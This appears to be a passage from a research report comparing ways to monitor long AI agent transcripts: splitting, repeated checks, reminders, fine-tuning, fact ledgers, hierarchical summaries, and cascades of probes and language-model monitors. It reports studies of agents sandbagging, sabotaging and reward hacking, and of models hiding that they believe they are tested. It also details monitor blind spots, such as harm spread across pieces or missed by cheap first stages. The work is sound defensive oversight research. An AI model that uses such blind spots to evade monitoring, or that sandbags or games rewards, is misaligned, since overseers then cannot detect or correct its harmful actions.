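A small experiment on MALT compared splitting transcripts into 20-message pieces with reading them whole. It used 260 sandbagging transcripts and 293 harmless ones, none longer than 150,000 tokens. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, gave scores from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. Of the sandbagging transcripts that the whole-transcript monitor missed, splitting caught about 93% of those where the agent solved only part of a problem, 86% of those where it imitated a weaker model, and 45% of those where it refused the work. The whole-transcript monitor did better on only one transcript.

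Splitting did little to improve the detection of sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent dwelt on things irrelevant to its task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up when it could have continued. Researchers had told the agent how to misbehave in every case in the test except those 17, so the gains may not carry over to sandbagging that arises without prompting.

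Splitting may have helped because the monitor is more accurate when the evidence is mixed with less harmless work. Length may not be the main reason, since GPT-4.1 mini accepts a million tokens and splitting improved results on the shorter transcripts too.

Splitting should also produce more false alarms, just as scoring every action does. If the monitor flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of harmless transcripts with 50 pieces. The MALT experiment produced no false alarms, but it included only 293 harmless transcripts, so the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

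A company can raise the threshold to compensate, but it then loses much of the gain from splitting. Suppose that, at a 2% false positive rate, a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in short transcripts but 40% in long ones, because it is worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones in long transcripts. If the company splits a long transcript into 50 short pieces, it has to hold the false positive rate at 0.04% per piece to keep it at 2% overall. In the normal model, splitting then raises recall from 40% to about 50%, rather than to the 90% the monitor would catch at a 2% rate per piece.

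In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give an example of how the combining rule affects false alarms. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, they built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. The probes score every token, so there must be a rule for combining the scores. The long prompts in the table contain up to about a million tokens.

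| How the probe combines scores | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Misses, long prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest scores anywhere in the prompt | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging the token scores across a long prompt hides a short harmful request, while taking the highest scores flags most harmless long prompts. Averaging over neighbouring tokens before taking the highest scores removes isolated high scores, whereas a real request usually raises the scores of several tokens in a row. The three probes also differ in other ways, so the rule for combining scores may not explain the whole difference in their results.

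### Harm that crosses the cuts

Splitting can divide a harmful passage between two pieces. If pieces are 20,000 tokens long, this happens to about 10% of 2,000-token passages. If each piece repeats the last 2,000 tokens of the one before, every such passage appears whole in at least one piece. The monitor then reads 20,000 tokens for every 18,000 new ones, about 11% more than without the overlap.

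Overlap between pieces doesn't help when the evidence is far apart, as when an agent breaks a rule that the user set hours earlier. Software can copy the user's opening instructions into every piece, but the decisive fact may be an approval or a test result from the middle of the session.

A different rule can help when each piece looks slightly suspicious by itself. The next table again assumes 50 pieces, independent errors and a 2% false positive rate for the whole transcript. "Strong" evidence is what a monitor catches 90% of the time in a short transcript, and "weak" evidence raises a piece's score by one standard deviation.

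| Evidence | Recall, highest score | Recall, sum of scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong, in one piece | 50% | 6% |
| Weak, in each of ten pieces | 10% | 26% |

The company's choice of rule therefore prioritises detecting one kind of harm over another. Neither rule can detect the harm if every piece looks entirely harmless on its own.

### Checking again as the transcript grows

In incremental monitoring, the monitor reads everything up to one action, gives a verdict, and later rereads from the start up to a later action. This keeps the earlier context that splitting discards, and each new action is at the end of the text when the monitor first sees it. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks helped. They also tested checking after only a sample of the actions, to reduce how much the monitor has to read.

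More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. Successive checks share most of their text, so their errors are probably correlated, and false alarms should accumulate more slowly than they would if each check covered a separate piece. But Martin and Roger did not measure false positives precisely, and some of the gain may come from monitors flagging more text overall, whether or not it is harmful.

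The main drawback is the cost of rereading. If the monitor checks a transcript of *T* tokens *k* times at equal intervals, it reads

*T*(*k* + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 50 checks, that is 25.5 times the length of the transcript. If the interval between checks stays the same, a transcript twice as long costs about four times as much.

Caching reduces this cost because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists these prices per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2: $8 for new tokens, $10 for new tokens that are also stored, and $0.20 for stored tokens that are reused. The table applies these prices, and those for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, to a transcript of 500,000 tokens. It leaves out the monitor's instructions and answers.

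| Way of reading | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 separate pieces | $4.00 | $0.05 |
| Whole transcript once | $4.00 | $0.25 |
| 50 growing extracts, with caching | $7.45 | $0.86 |
| 50 growing extracts, without caching | $102.00 | $6.16 |

With caching, repeated checks by Fable 5.2 cost less than twice as much as a single reading. For Haiku 5.5, splitting is by far the cheapest method, because Anthropic charges five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

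By default, stored text expires five minutes after its last use. An offline monitor can avoid this by running its checks back to back. But a monitor that follows an agent as it works may lose the stored text whenever the agent waits for a slow program, unless the company pays more to store the text for an hour.

### Reminders

A remedy that takes less compute is to insert, after each tool call, a line reminding the monitor to look for harmful actions. Martin and Roger tried this because their monitors could recognise an inserted command when the transcript stopped immediately after it. The monitor still reads the transcript only once, and a 30-token reminder after each of 1,000 tool calls would lengthen a 500,000-token transcript by 6%.

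In Martin and Roger's experiments, reminders helped monitors catch the obvious inserted commands. They did not help with the subtler MonitorBench actions when there were 300,000 harmless tokens before the action and another 300,000 after it. This may be because a reminder brings the monitor back to its task but does not help it tell whether an action was legitimate. A command that sends data to an unknown server is suspicious by itself, whereas switching off a firewall may be part of the agent's job.

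### Training on long transcripts

Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which means they trained the finished model further on examples of a particular task. They tried two kinds of 65,000-token examples.

One training set consisted of real transcripts with a harmful one-line command inserted. Training on it greatly improved results on the insertion test, which is very similar to the training set, but produced no statistically significant gain on the padded MonitorBench transcripts. Martin and Roger think the model mainly learned to notice commands that looked out of place.

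The other set consisted of artificial records, such as a log of company spending with a policy on which purchases needed approval. Training on these records helped slightly on the insertion test but made the model worse on the padded MonitorBench transcripts. Making the records more varied did not help. The large gain from inserted commands shows that the model could use long transcripts better than it had, but neither dataset taught it to monitor long transcripts in general.

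Training was much more effective for the probes. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe on short prompts, and it missed 88% of attacks in long ones. After training on long prompts as well, it missed 1.3%, while false positives on long prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%. However, a probe has a narrower task than a monitor that judges an agent's conduct, and the long prompts had a fairly uniform structure. The training also took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. The probe that averaged over ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3% without training on long prompts, so changing the combining rule achieved most of the gain with far fewer resources.

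### Reading extracts instead of the transcript

In the payment experiments, Yang and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two models. The first read the full transcript and extracted a ledger of relevant facts, such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid. The second read only the ledger and rated suspicion from 1 to 5. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's average scores for harmful and harmless transcripts rose from about 0 to more than 1.5 for most violations. All seven models got better at detecting payments from a forbidden budget, but the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder tasks.

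The comparison probably overstates the benefit of having two readers. The ledger model received separate instructions for each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor received only a general request to look for suspicious behaviour. Xu found that one specific sentence in the instructions could raise detection of leaks by about 25 percentage points, so better instructions alone might have produced part of the gain. A company also cannot write such instructions for a kind of harm it has not thought of.

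The ledger's neutral wording stopped models from refusing to assess the split payments, but in some cases the judge then gave those payments low scores. Three payments in a list look ordinary unless the ledger indicates that together they break a limit.

An extract-and-evaluate monitor keeps the transcript's original wording. One model reads the full transcript and selects suspicious steps, and another judges only those steps. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models this way on deliberately difficult transcripts and classified 200 failures from each. Of the 1,200 failures, the monitor missed the harm entirely in 621, described it but accepted an innocent explanation in 273, identified it but scored it too low in 272, and found only part of it in 34.

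Selecting steps therefore does not solve the problem of noticing them. Ben-Levi and colleagues used ordinary software to add hints to the transcript, such as warnings from security scanners, notes on actions outside the user's instructions, and links between a step that created a file and a later step that used it. The hints corrected about a quarter of the failures. At a 5% false positive rate, they raised recall for five of the six models, by up to 19 percentage points. The best model still caught only 52% of harmful transcripts, and a fleet producing 500,000 transcripts a week would generate 25,000 false flags a week at that rate.

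The links should help most with harm spread over distant steps, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers removed the links and kept the other hints, recall fell for one of three models and rose for the other two. That test had only 200 harmless transcripts, so ten of them determined the threshold.

With hints in place, the judge's quality mattered more than the selector's. When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs, recall was 18%. Recall rose to 31% when the stronger Qwen3.6-Flash selected the steps, and to 46% when it judged them. The judge is also cheaper to upgrade because it reads much less text.

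### Summaries of summaries

Splitting and extraction work on one transcript at a time, so they cannot reveal harm that appears only across several. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic uses to detect such harm. A model summarises each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the user's activity and any possible harm.

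The report gives a harm rating, which staff use to decide what to review, and cites particular interactions. Reviewers open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its list of harms did not specifically cover them.

The higher level adds very little computation. If 300 interactions contain 100,000 tokens each, the lower level processes 30 million tokens. At 300 tokens per summary, the higher level processes 90,000, or 0.3% as many.

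To check for lost information, Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. These figures are reassuring about typical interactions, but much less so about rare harm. If one interaction in 1,000 contained a subtle harmful action and the summariser left out every such action, 99.9% of summaries could still be complete.

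The summariser also has to read the long original, so it can overlook the same command that a monitor would. Even if it notices the command, it may leave it out of a summary perhaps a thousandth as long. References let reviewers check what a summary contains, but they don't show what it left out. The random sample can reveal omissions, but only in the few interactions that reviewers open.

Summarisation is much more reliable for detecting repeated harmful acts than single ones. If an account makes 200 fraudulent clicks in separate interactions and the summariser leaves out half of them, the higher-level model still receives 100. But if an agent copies a password once and the summary omits it, the higher-level model can't detect it. Sumers and colleagues therefore use the system alongside classifiers that examine individual interactions.

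The experiments used different transcripts, monitors and measures, so the gains in the table can't be used to rank the remedies. The last column is partly inferred from how each method works.

| Remedy | Added cost | Measured gain | Harm it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Repeated instructions, plus any overlap | Caught 45–93% of earlier misses for three kinds of sandbagging, few or none for three others | Harm whose evidence lies in different pieces |
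| Repeated checks | 50 checks with Fable 5.2 cost 1.9 times one reading with caching, 25.5 times without | Higher recall with more frequent checks | Harm that depends on a detail much earlier in the transcript |
| Reminders | A little extra text | Better detection of obvious commands | Subtle actions deep in a long transcript |
| Fine-tuning | Long training examples | Large on a test resembling the training data, none or negative on MonitorBench | Harm unlike the training examples |
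| Ledger of facts | A short second reading | Score gap rose from about 0 to over 1.5 for most violations | Facts left out, and patterns that look ordinary in a list |
| Extracts with hints | Automated analysis and a short second reading | Up to 19 points more recall than extracts alone | Steps not selected, and harm with a plausible excuse |
| Hierarchical summaries | Less than 1% more reading at the higher level | Revealed harmful patterns across interactions | A single detail that the lower level leaves out |

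## Experiments: dividing a fixed budget among cheap and expensive monitors

At Anthropic's list prices, checking a 500,000-token transcript can cost five cents or a hundred dollars, depending on the model and on how often it rereads the text. A company running many agents can't spend a hundred dollars on every transcript, so it has to decide which ones get the better monitor.

Suppose the company can spend an average of *B* per transcript. A cheap monitor costs *c*₁ and reads everything, while an expensive one costs *c*₂ and reads a share *f*. The budget requires

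*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂ ≤ *B*,

so the expensive monitor can read at most (*B* − *c*₁)/*c*₂ of the transcripts. The company still has to choose which ones.

### Ranking transcripts by likelihood ratio

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the general form of this problem in 1933. For any piece of evidence *x*, such as a monitor's score, the likelihood ratio is

*L*(*x*) = share of harmful transcripts with *x* / share of harmless transcripts with *x*.

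Neyman and Pearson proved that, among all rules that select the same share of harmless transcripts, the rule that selects those with the highest likelihood ratios first catches the largest number of harmful ones. When harm is rare, nearly every transcript the expensive monitor reads is harmless, so limiting how many harmless transcripts are selected is nearly the same as limiting how many transcripts it reads.

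In this invented example, a cheap monitor sorts transcripts by the most suspicious thing it finds.

| What the cheap monitor finds | Share of harmful transcripts | Share of harmless transcripts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data sent to an unknown server | 25% | 0.2% | 125 |
| A changed security setting | 30% | 0.8% | 37.5 |
| Deleted files | 35% | 7% | 5 |
| None of these | 10% | 92% | 0.11 |

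If the expensive monitor can read 1% of transcripts, it should read the first two groups, which contain 55% of the harm. The deleted-files group contains more harm than either of these, but if the monitor started there, it could read only a seventh of the group and would reach 5% of the harm. Even in the group with the highest ratio, 125, only about one transcript in 800 is harmful at a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

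Transcripts also differ in length, so some cost more to read. A transcript that costs ten times as much to read as another needs ten times the likelihood ratio to get the same priority, assuming the expensive monitor is equally accurate on both.

With a single score in the normal model, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so the company only needs a threshold on the score. With two monitors whose scores are independent within the harmful group and within the harmless group, the company can multiply their likelihood ratios, so ratios of 20 and 5 give a combined ratio of 100. If the monitors react to the same features, multiplying counts the same evidence twice.

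*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) as applying the Neyman–Pearson lemma to several monitors at once to maximise recall under limits on the cost of monitoring and of intervening. Research on AI control protocols commonly measures safety at a small, fixed audit budget.

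### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let the cheap monitor cost 1 and catch 90% of harmful transcripts. It passes 2% of all transcripts to an expensive monitor, which costs 100 and catches 95% of the harmful ones it receives. Then

cost per transcript = 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3

recall = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

If the company spent the same money on the expensive monitor alone, the monitor could read a random 3% of transcripts and would catch 0.03 × 95% = 2.85% of the harm, a thirtieth as much as the cascade. Giving every transcript to the expensive monitor would catch 95% of the harm but cost 33 times as much as the cascade.

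The second stage lowers recall from 90% to 85.5% but reduces false alarms. With 500,000 transcripts and 50 human reviews a week, the cheap monitor alone could catch only 35% of harmful transcripts in the normal model. The cascade catches 85.5% if the expensive monitor dismisses 99.5% of the false alarms it receives. In a fleet ten times as large, with the same 50 reviews, the expensive monitor would have to dismiss 99.95%.

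A company may know the expensive monitor's recall on all harmful transcripts, but not on the ones the cheap monitor forwards to it. If the expensive monitor catches 95% of all harmful transcripts, the cascade's recall depends on how often both monitors miss the same ones.

| Misses of the two monitors | Recall if both must flag (cascade) | Recall if either may flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expensive monitor misses only what the cheap one also misses | 90% | 95% |
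| Unrelated | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| No transcript missed by both | 85% | 100% |

Shared misses therefore help a cascade slightly, because the cheap monitor discards fewer transcripts that the expensive one would have caught. But they remove the benefit of letting either monitor raise a flag, which also costs 101 per transcript because both monitors have to read every one.

The more serious problem is that if the cheap monitor never flags some kind of harm, the cascade catches none of it, however good the second stage is. Having the expensive monitor read a random 3% of all transcripts would still catch 2.85% of it. A company can reduce this risk by adding to the cascade a random 1% of the transcripts that the cheap monitor clears, for the expensive monitor to read. This adds about 1 to the cost of 3. If the unflagged harm occurs ten times a week, the company has a 9% chance of catching a case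 this way within a week and a 62% chance within ten weeks. After catching one, it can change the cheap monitor.

If the budget grows with the fleet, the cascade's recall stays at 85.5%. In the next table, the total budget instead stays fixed as the fleet grows. The calculation uses the normal model for the cheap monitor, keeps the expensive monitor's recall at 95%, and divides the budget between them in roughly the best way.

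| Growth of fleet | Budget per transcript | Share the cheap monitor reads | Share of those passed on | Recall, cascade | Recall, random expensive reading |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 100% | 2% | 85.5% | 2.85% |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 100% | 0.5% | 74% | 1.4% |
| 3 times | 1 | 83% | 0.2% | 54% | 0.95% |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 25% | 0.2% | 16% | 0.29% |

The company can respond to the first doubling of the fleet by passing fewer transcripts to the expensive monitor, which lowers the cascade's recall by about 12 points. Once the fleet has tripled, the budget is too small to run the cheap monitor on every transcript, and recall then falls in proportion to the budget per transcript. The price of the cheap monitor therefore determines the largest fleet that a fixed budget can fully cover.

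### Probes as the first stage

Probes take almost no extra compute to run because the agent's model has already computed the activations they read. A company needs access to those activations to use probes, and it usually lacks that access when the agent runs on another company's model.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test sets included medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. The probes needed about a millionth as much compute to run as medium-sized language-model monitors and scored about as well on area under the ROC curve. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

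McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as an initial filter with a false positive rate of 20–40%, because it catches far more at that rate than at lower ones. But even if the filter is free, passing on 20–40% of traffic cuts costs only 2.5- to 5-fold compared with running the second stage on everything. The savings they measured were similar. For equal performance, a probe combined with a language model typically cost a third to a half as much as the language model alone. One fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well when it read only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when it read all of them. No combination beat the strongest language model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

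Their way of choosing uncertain cases would not work in a real fleet. They sent the cases with scores closest to the median to the expensive monitor, then averaged the two monitors' scores. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell between the high-stakes cases and the rest. When harm is rare, the median transcript is an ordinary harmless one. In the normal model, with a probe whose area under the curve is 0.91, the middle 40% of scores would contain about 8% of harmful transcripts, while the top 40% would contain 95%.

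How probes compare with language models depends partly on the training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. A company that has already labelled cases from its own agents is therefore much better placed to use probes than one starting with invented examples. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also found that probes were better than much larger language models, including GPT-4o-mini, at recognising harmful prompts.

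### Two-stage classifiers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested several first stages for a two-stage monitor in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The second stage was always a classifier as large as the model it protected. The first stage was one of three types: a probe, a copy of the protected model with only its last layer retrained, or a smaller language model. For illustration, they put the probe's compute at 0.1% of the second-stage classifier's and the retrained layer's at 4.25%.

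Both did better than the smaller language models at the same total cost, and each cut the system's cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. By the cost formula, a tenfold saving requires the probe to pass on fewer than 10% of harmless prompts and the retrained layer to pass on fewer than 6%.

Some two-stage systems slightly outperformed the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making unrelated errors. The first stage removed many prompts that the large classifier would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly. At a fixed threshold, a cascade can't have higher recall than its second stage alone, but having fewer false alarms allows the company to lower that threshold and catch more.

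A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported results for such systems at a larger scale. In its first cascade, a small language model read every exchange and passed about 10% to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which took about three times as much compute to run. The system used 5.4 times less compute than an older single classifier. The more efficient second-stage model alone cut compute threefold, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8. The first stage used 77% of the remaining compute, which agrees with the formula: (1/3)/(1/3 + 0.1) = 77%.

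Replacing the small language model with a probe removed almost all of the first stage's compute. The team ran this version alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and monitoring compute fell by a further factor of eight, again matching the formula: (1/3 + 0.1)/0.055 = 7.9. This system brought the compute used by Anthropic's real-time checks down to about 1%.

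The second stage in this version combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The scores are logits, or logarithms of odds, so adding them closely resembles multiplying likelihood ratios. On about 7,000 test exchanges, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores were with each other. Probes may therefore add some of the independence that seems to be missing when leading language models monitor one another.

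There is only weak evidence that the cheaper system is also more reliable. Testers seeking detailed weapons information found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts with the first cascade and one in 198,000 attempts with the probe version. Even if both had the same true failure rate, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing at most one failure in 198,000 attempts. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which is low enough for automatic refusals. But at that rate, a fleet producing 500,000 transcripts a week would generate 250 flags, five times as many as reviewers can read in the earlier example.

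Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a probe to decide the clearest cases. Prompts with very low probe scores passed, those with very high scores counted as requests for help with cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the rest. This saves money on both kinds of clear case, but when the probe wrongly gives a prompt a very high score, it causes a false alarm that no second monitor can correct.

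A cascade of the probe and Flash, which sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade matched Flash for far less money. In measuring error, they also weight false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Flash and the chosen probe both missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts, but the probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary ones and Flash 0.3%.

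In their experiments, spending more did not always improve monitoring. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash but was the worse second stage at every budget. Used alone, Pro missed 16% of short harmful prompts, about twice as many as Flash, although it raised fewer false alarms.

| Cascade | Share sent to the second stage | Saving |
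|---|---:|---:|
| McKenzie and colleagues: probe, then 8-billion-parameter model | 40% | 2- to 3-fold |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues: probe or retrained layer, then full-size classifier | Varied | More than 10-fold |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues: small language model, then Haiku 4.5 | About 10% | About 1.8-fold from the cascade itself |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues: probe, then probe and Haiku 4.5 | About 5.5% | A further 8-fold |
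| Kramár and colleagues: probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 8% in one version | Up to about 50-fold |

### Cheap monitors for agents

All of these experiments use prompts or exchanges with a chatbot, mostly about weapons or hacking. An agent's harmful action may look routine out of context, so a cheap first stage may find it harder to detect. The cascade that Felicia and colleagues tested on agent transcripts cut the cost by about three-quarters but lost nearly two-thirds of the timely detections.

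A cheap monitor can see the full context if it is the model that already has the conversation in memory. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude answers with the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The extra cost is small because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

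With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Used as a first stage, it would therefore preserve 78% of the classifier's flags while passing on little more than 1% of conversations. These figures measure agreement between two monitors, so they don't account for harm that both miss. However, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so its misses differ at least partly from theirs.

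Long agent sessions would make self-assessment more expensive, because each assessment covers the whole session so far. At Anthropic's list price for stored text, assessing a 500,000-token session after each of 1,000 tool calls would cost about $50 with Fable 5.2. Assessing it after every fiftieth call would cost about $1. Anthropic's own costs may be lower.

The interpretability company Goodfire has applied probes to reward hacking, a problem closer to agents' own misconduct, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this behavior and probes that detect the signal as the model works.

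*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) compared a probe with a language-model monitor on the same multi-step tasks, using an agent that ran on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. The monitors checked whether the agent was repeating itself, drifting off its task or stuck, not whether it was causing harm. The language-model monitor checked every second step and took up about 11% of the running time, while the probe added no measurable time.

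The best probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, but on only 35 examples, ten of which showed a problem, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to nearly 1. Khan and Khan also picked this probe as the best of four, each reading a different layer of the model. A second round of data collection produced just three problem cases, too few to calculate a value. The labels came from the language-model monitor, so the probe learned to reproduce that monitor's judgements, including its mistakes, and some of the training tasks appeared again in the evaluation. The study shows that running a probe beside an agent takes little compute, but gives little idea of how much such a probe would catch in unfamiliar work.

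### Translating activations into text

A reviewer can learn little from a probe's numerical score about what the model was doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

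Such evidence matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor that reads only transcripts would miss that reasoning, however much the company spent on the monitor. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

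However, translating activations into text would be too expensive for a first stage. Describing one activation means running a copy of the full model to write several words, so describing one for every token would cost more than running the agent. A company could afford this only for short passages that a cheaper monitor had already selected.

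## Studies of people who watch for rare events

People usually make the final judgement on the transcripts that remain after automated monitoring. Engineers worry that these reviewers will suffer from "alert fatigue", and sometimes use the same phrase for a model that misses things. The phrase covers at least four effects. People detect fewer targets after watching for a long time (the vigilance decrement), and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). They also respond less to alarms that are usually false, and they notice problems late when they supervise too much at once. A remedy for one of these effects can make another worse, so they are worth separating.

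### Watching for a long time

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like device for moments when its hand jumped two steps instead of one. After the first half-hour they detected fewer jumps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In later studies the decline typically appeared within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

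Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer targets as a watch goes on. People may raise their threshold for reporting a target, or they may get worse at telling targets from everything else, which is measured as a lower *d′*. In the 1970s, reviewers mostly attributed the decline to a higher threshold. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that *d′* fell in the great majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71.

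Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss is an artefact. If people raise their threshold, both detections and false alarms should fall. But in many experiments people already make almost no false alarms, so only detections can fall, and the result looks like a lower *d′*. To test this, they asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also contained creatures without four legs, which attracted more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to the two kinds of creature, the threshold still rose but the loss of *d′* disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think they justify concluding that *d′* never falls. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decrement as an open question.

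The vigilance decrement probably matters less for someone who reads finished transcripts than for someone who watches agents live. A watcher who looked away could miss Mackworth's brief targets, but a transcript stays on the screen. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* likewise distinguishes the brief signals of vigilance experiments from X-ray images, which radiologists can examine for as long as they like. US airport screeners work at the X-ray machine for at most 30 minutes at a time, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where that limit came from.

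Some of the decline may come from learning rather than tiredness. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which suggests that people at first overestimate how often targets will appear, then report fewer as they learn how rare the targets are. That part of the decline would be a form of the prevalence effect, and rest would not reverse it.

### Searching for something rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare. The table below gives their figures, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

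Experts are also prone to missing rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had breast-screening specialists read the same cancers in their ordinary clinical work and in a test where cancers were common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for much rarer targets in a game about finding illegal items. The game's results come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

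| Study | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rarer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, laboratory search | 7% (half of trials had a target) | 30% (1% of trials) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% (test with many cancers) | 30% (clinical work) |
| Mitroff and Biggs, game | 8% (items in more than 1% of searches) | 73% (items in less than 0.15%) |

Players of the game had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the 73%. Reviewers would also have fewer chances to learn what unusual kinds of harm look like. A reviewer might see stolen passwords every week and a sabotaged experiment once in two years.

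The low-prevalence effect is mainly a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People required much stronger evidence when targets were rare (effect size 1.80), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (*d′*) showed no reliable change. Smaller studies found larger effects, possibly because researchers published striking results more readily, so the true average could be lower.

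Raising the threshold is reasonable for someone who wants to make as few errors as possible. If a miss costs *K* times as much as a false alarm and a share π of cases are harmful, the threshold with the lowest expected cost in the normal model is

*t* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − π)/(π*K*)].

If *d′* = 3 and a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1.5 when half of cases are harmful, and the observer misses 7% of the harmful ones. When only 1% of cases are harmful, the best threshold rises to about 3.0, and the observer misses 51%. People in the 2005 experiment missed fewer than that, so they moved their threshold less than the formula's optimum. But a missed theft of data does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm (*K* = 99), the best threshold at a base rate of 1% returns to 1.5.

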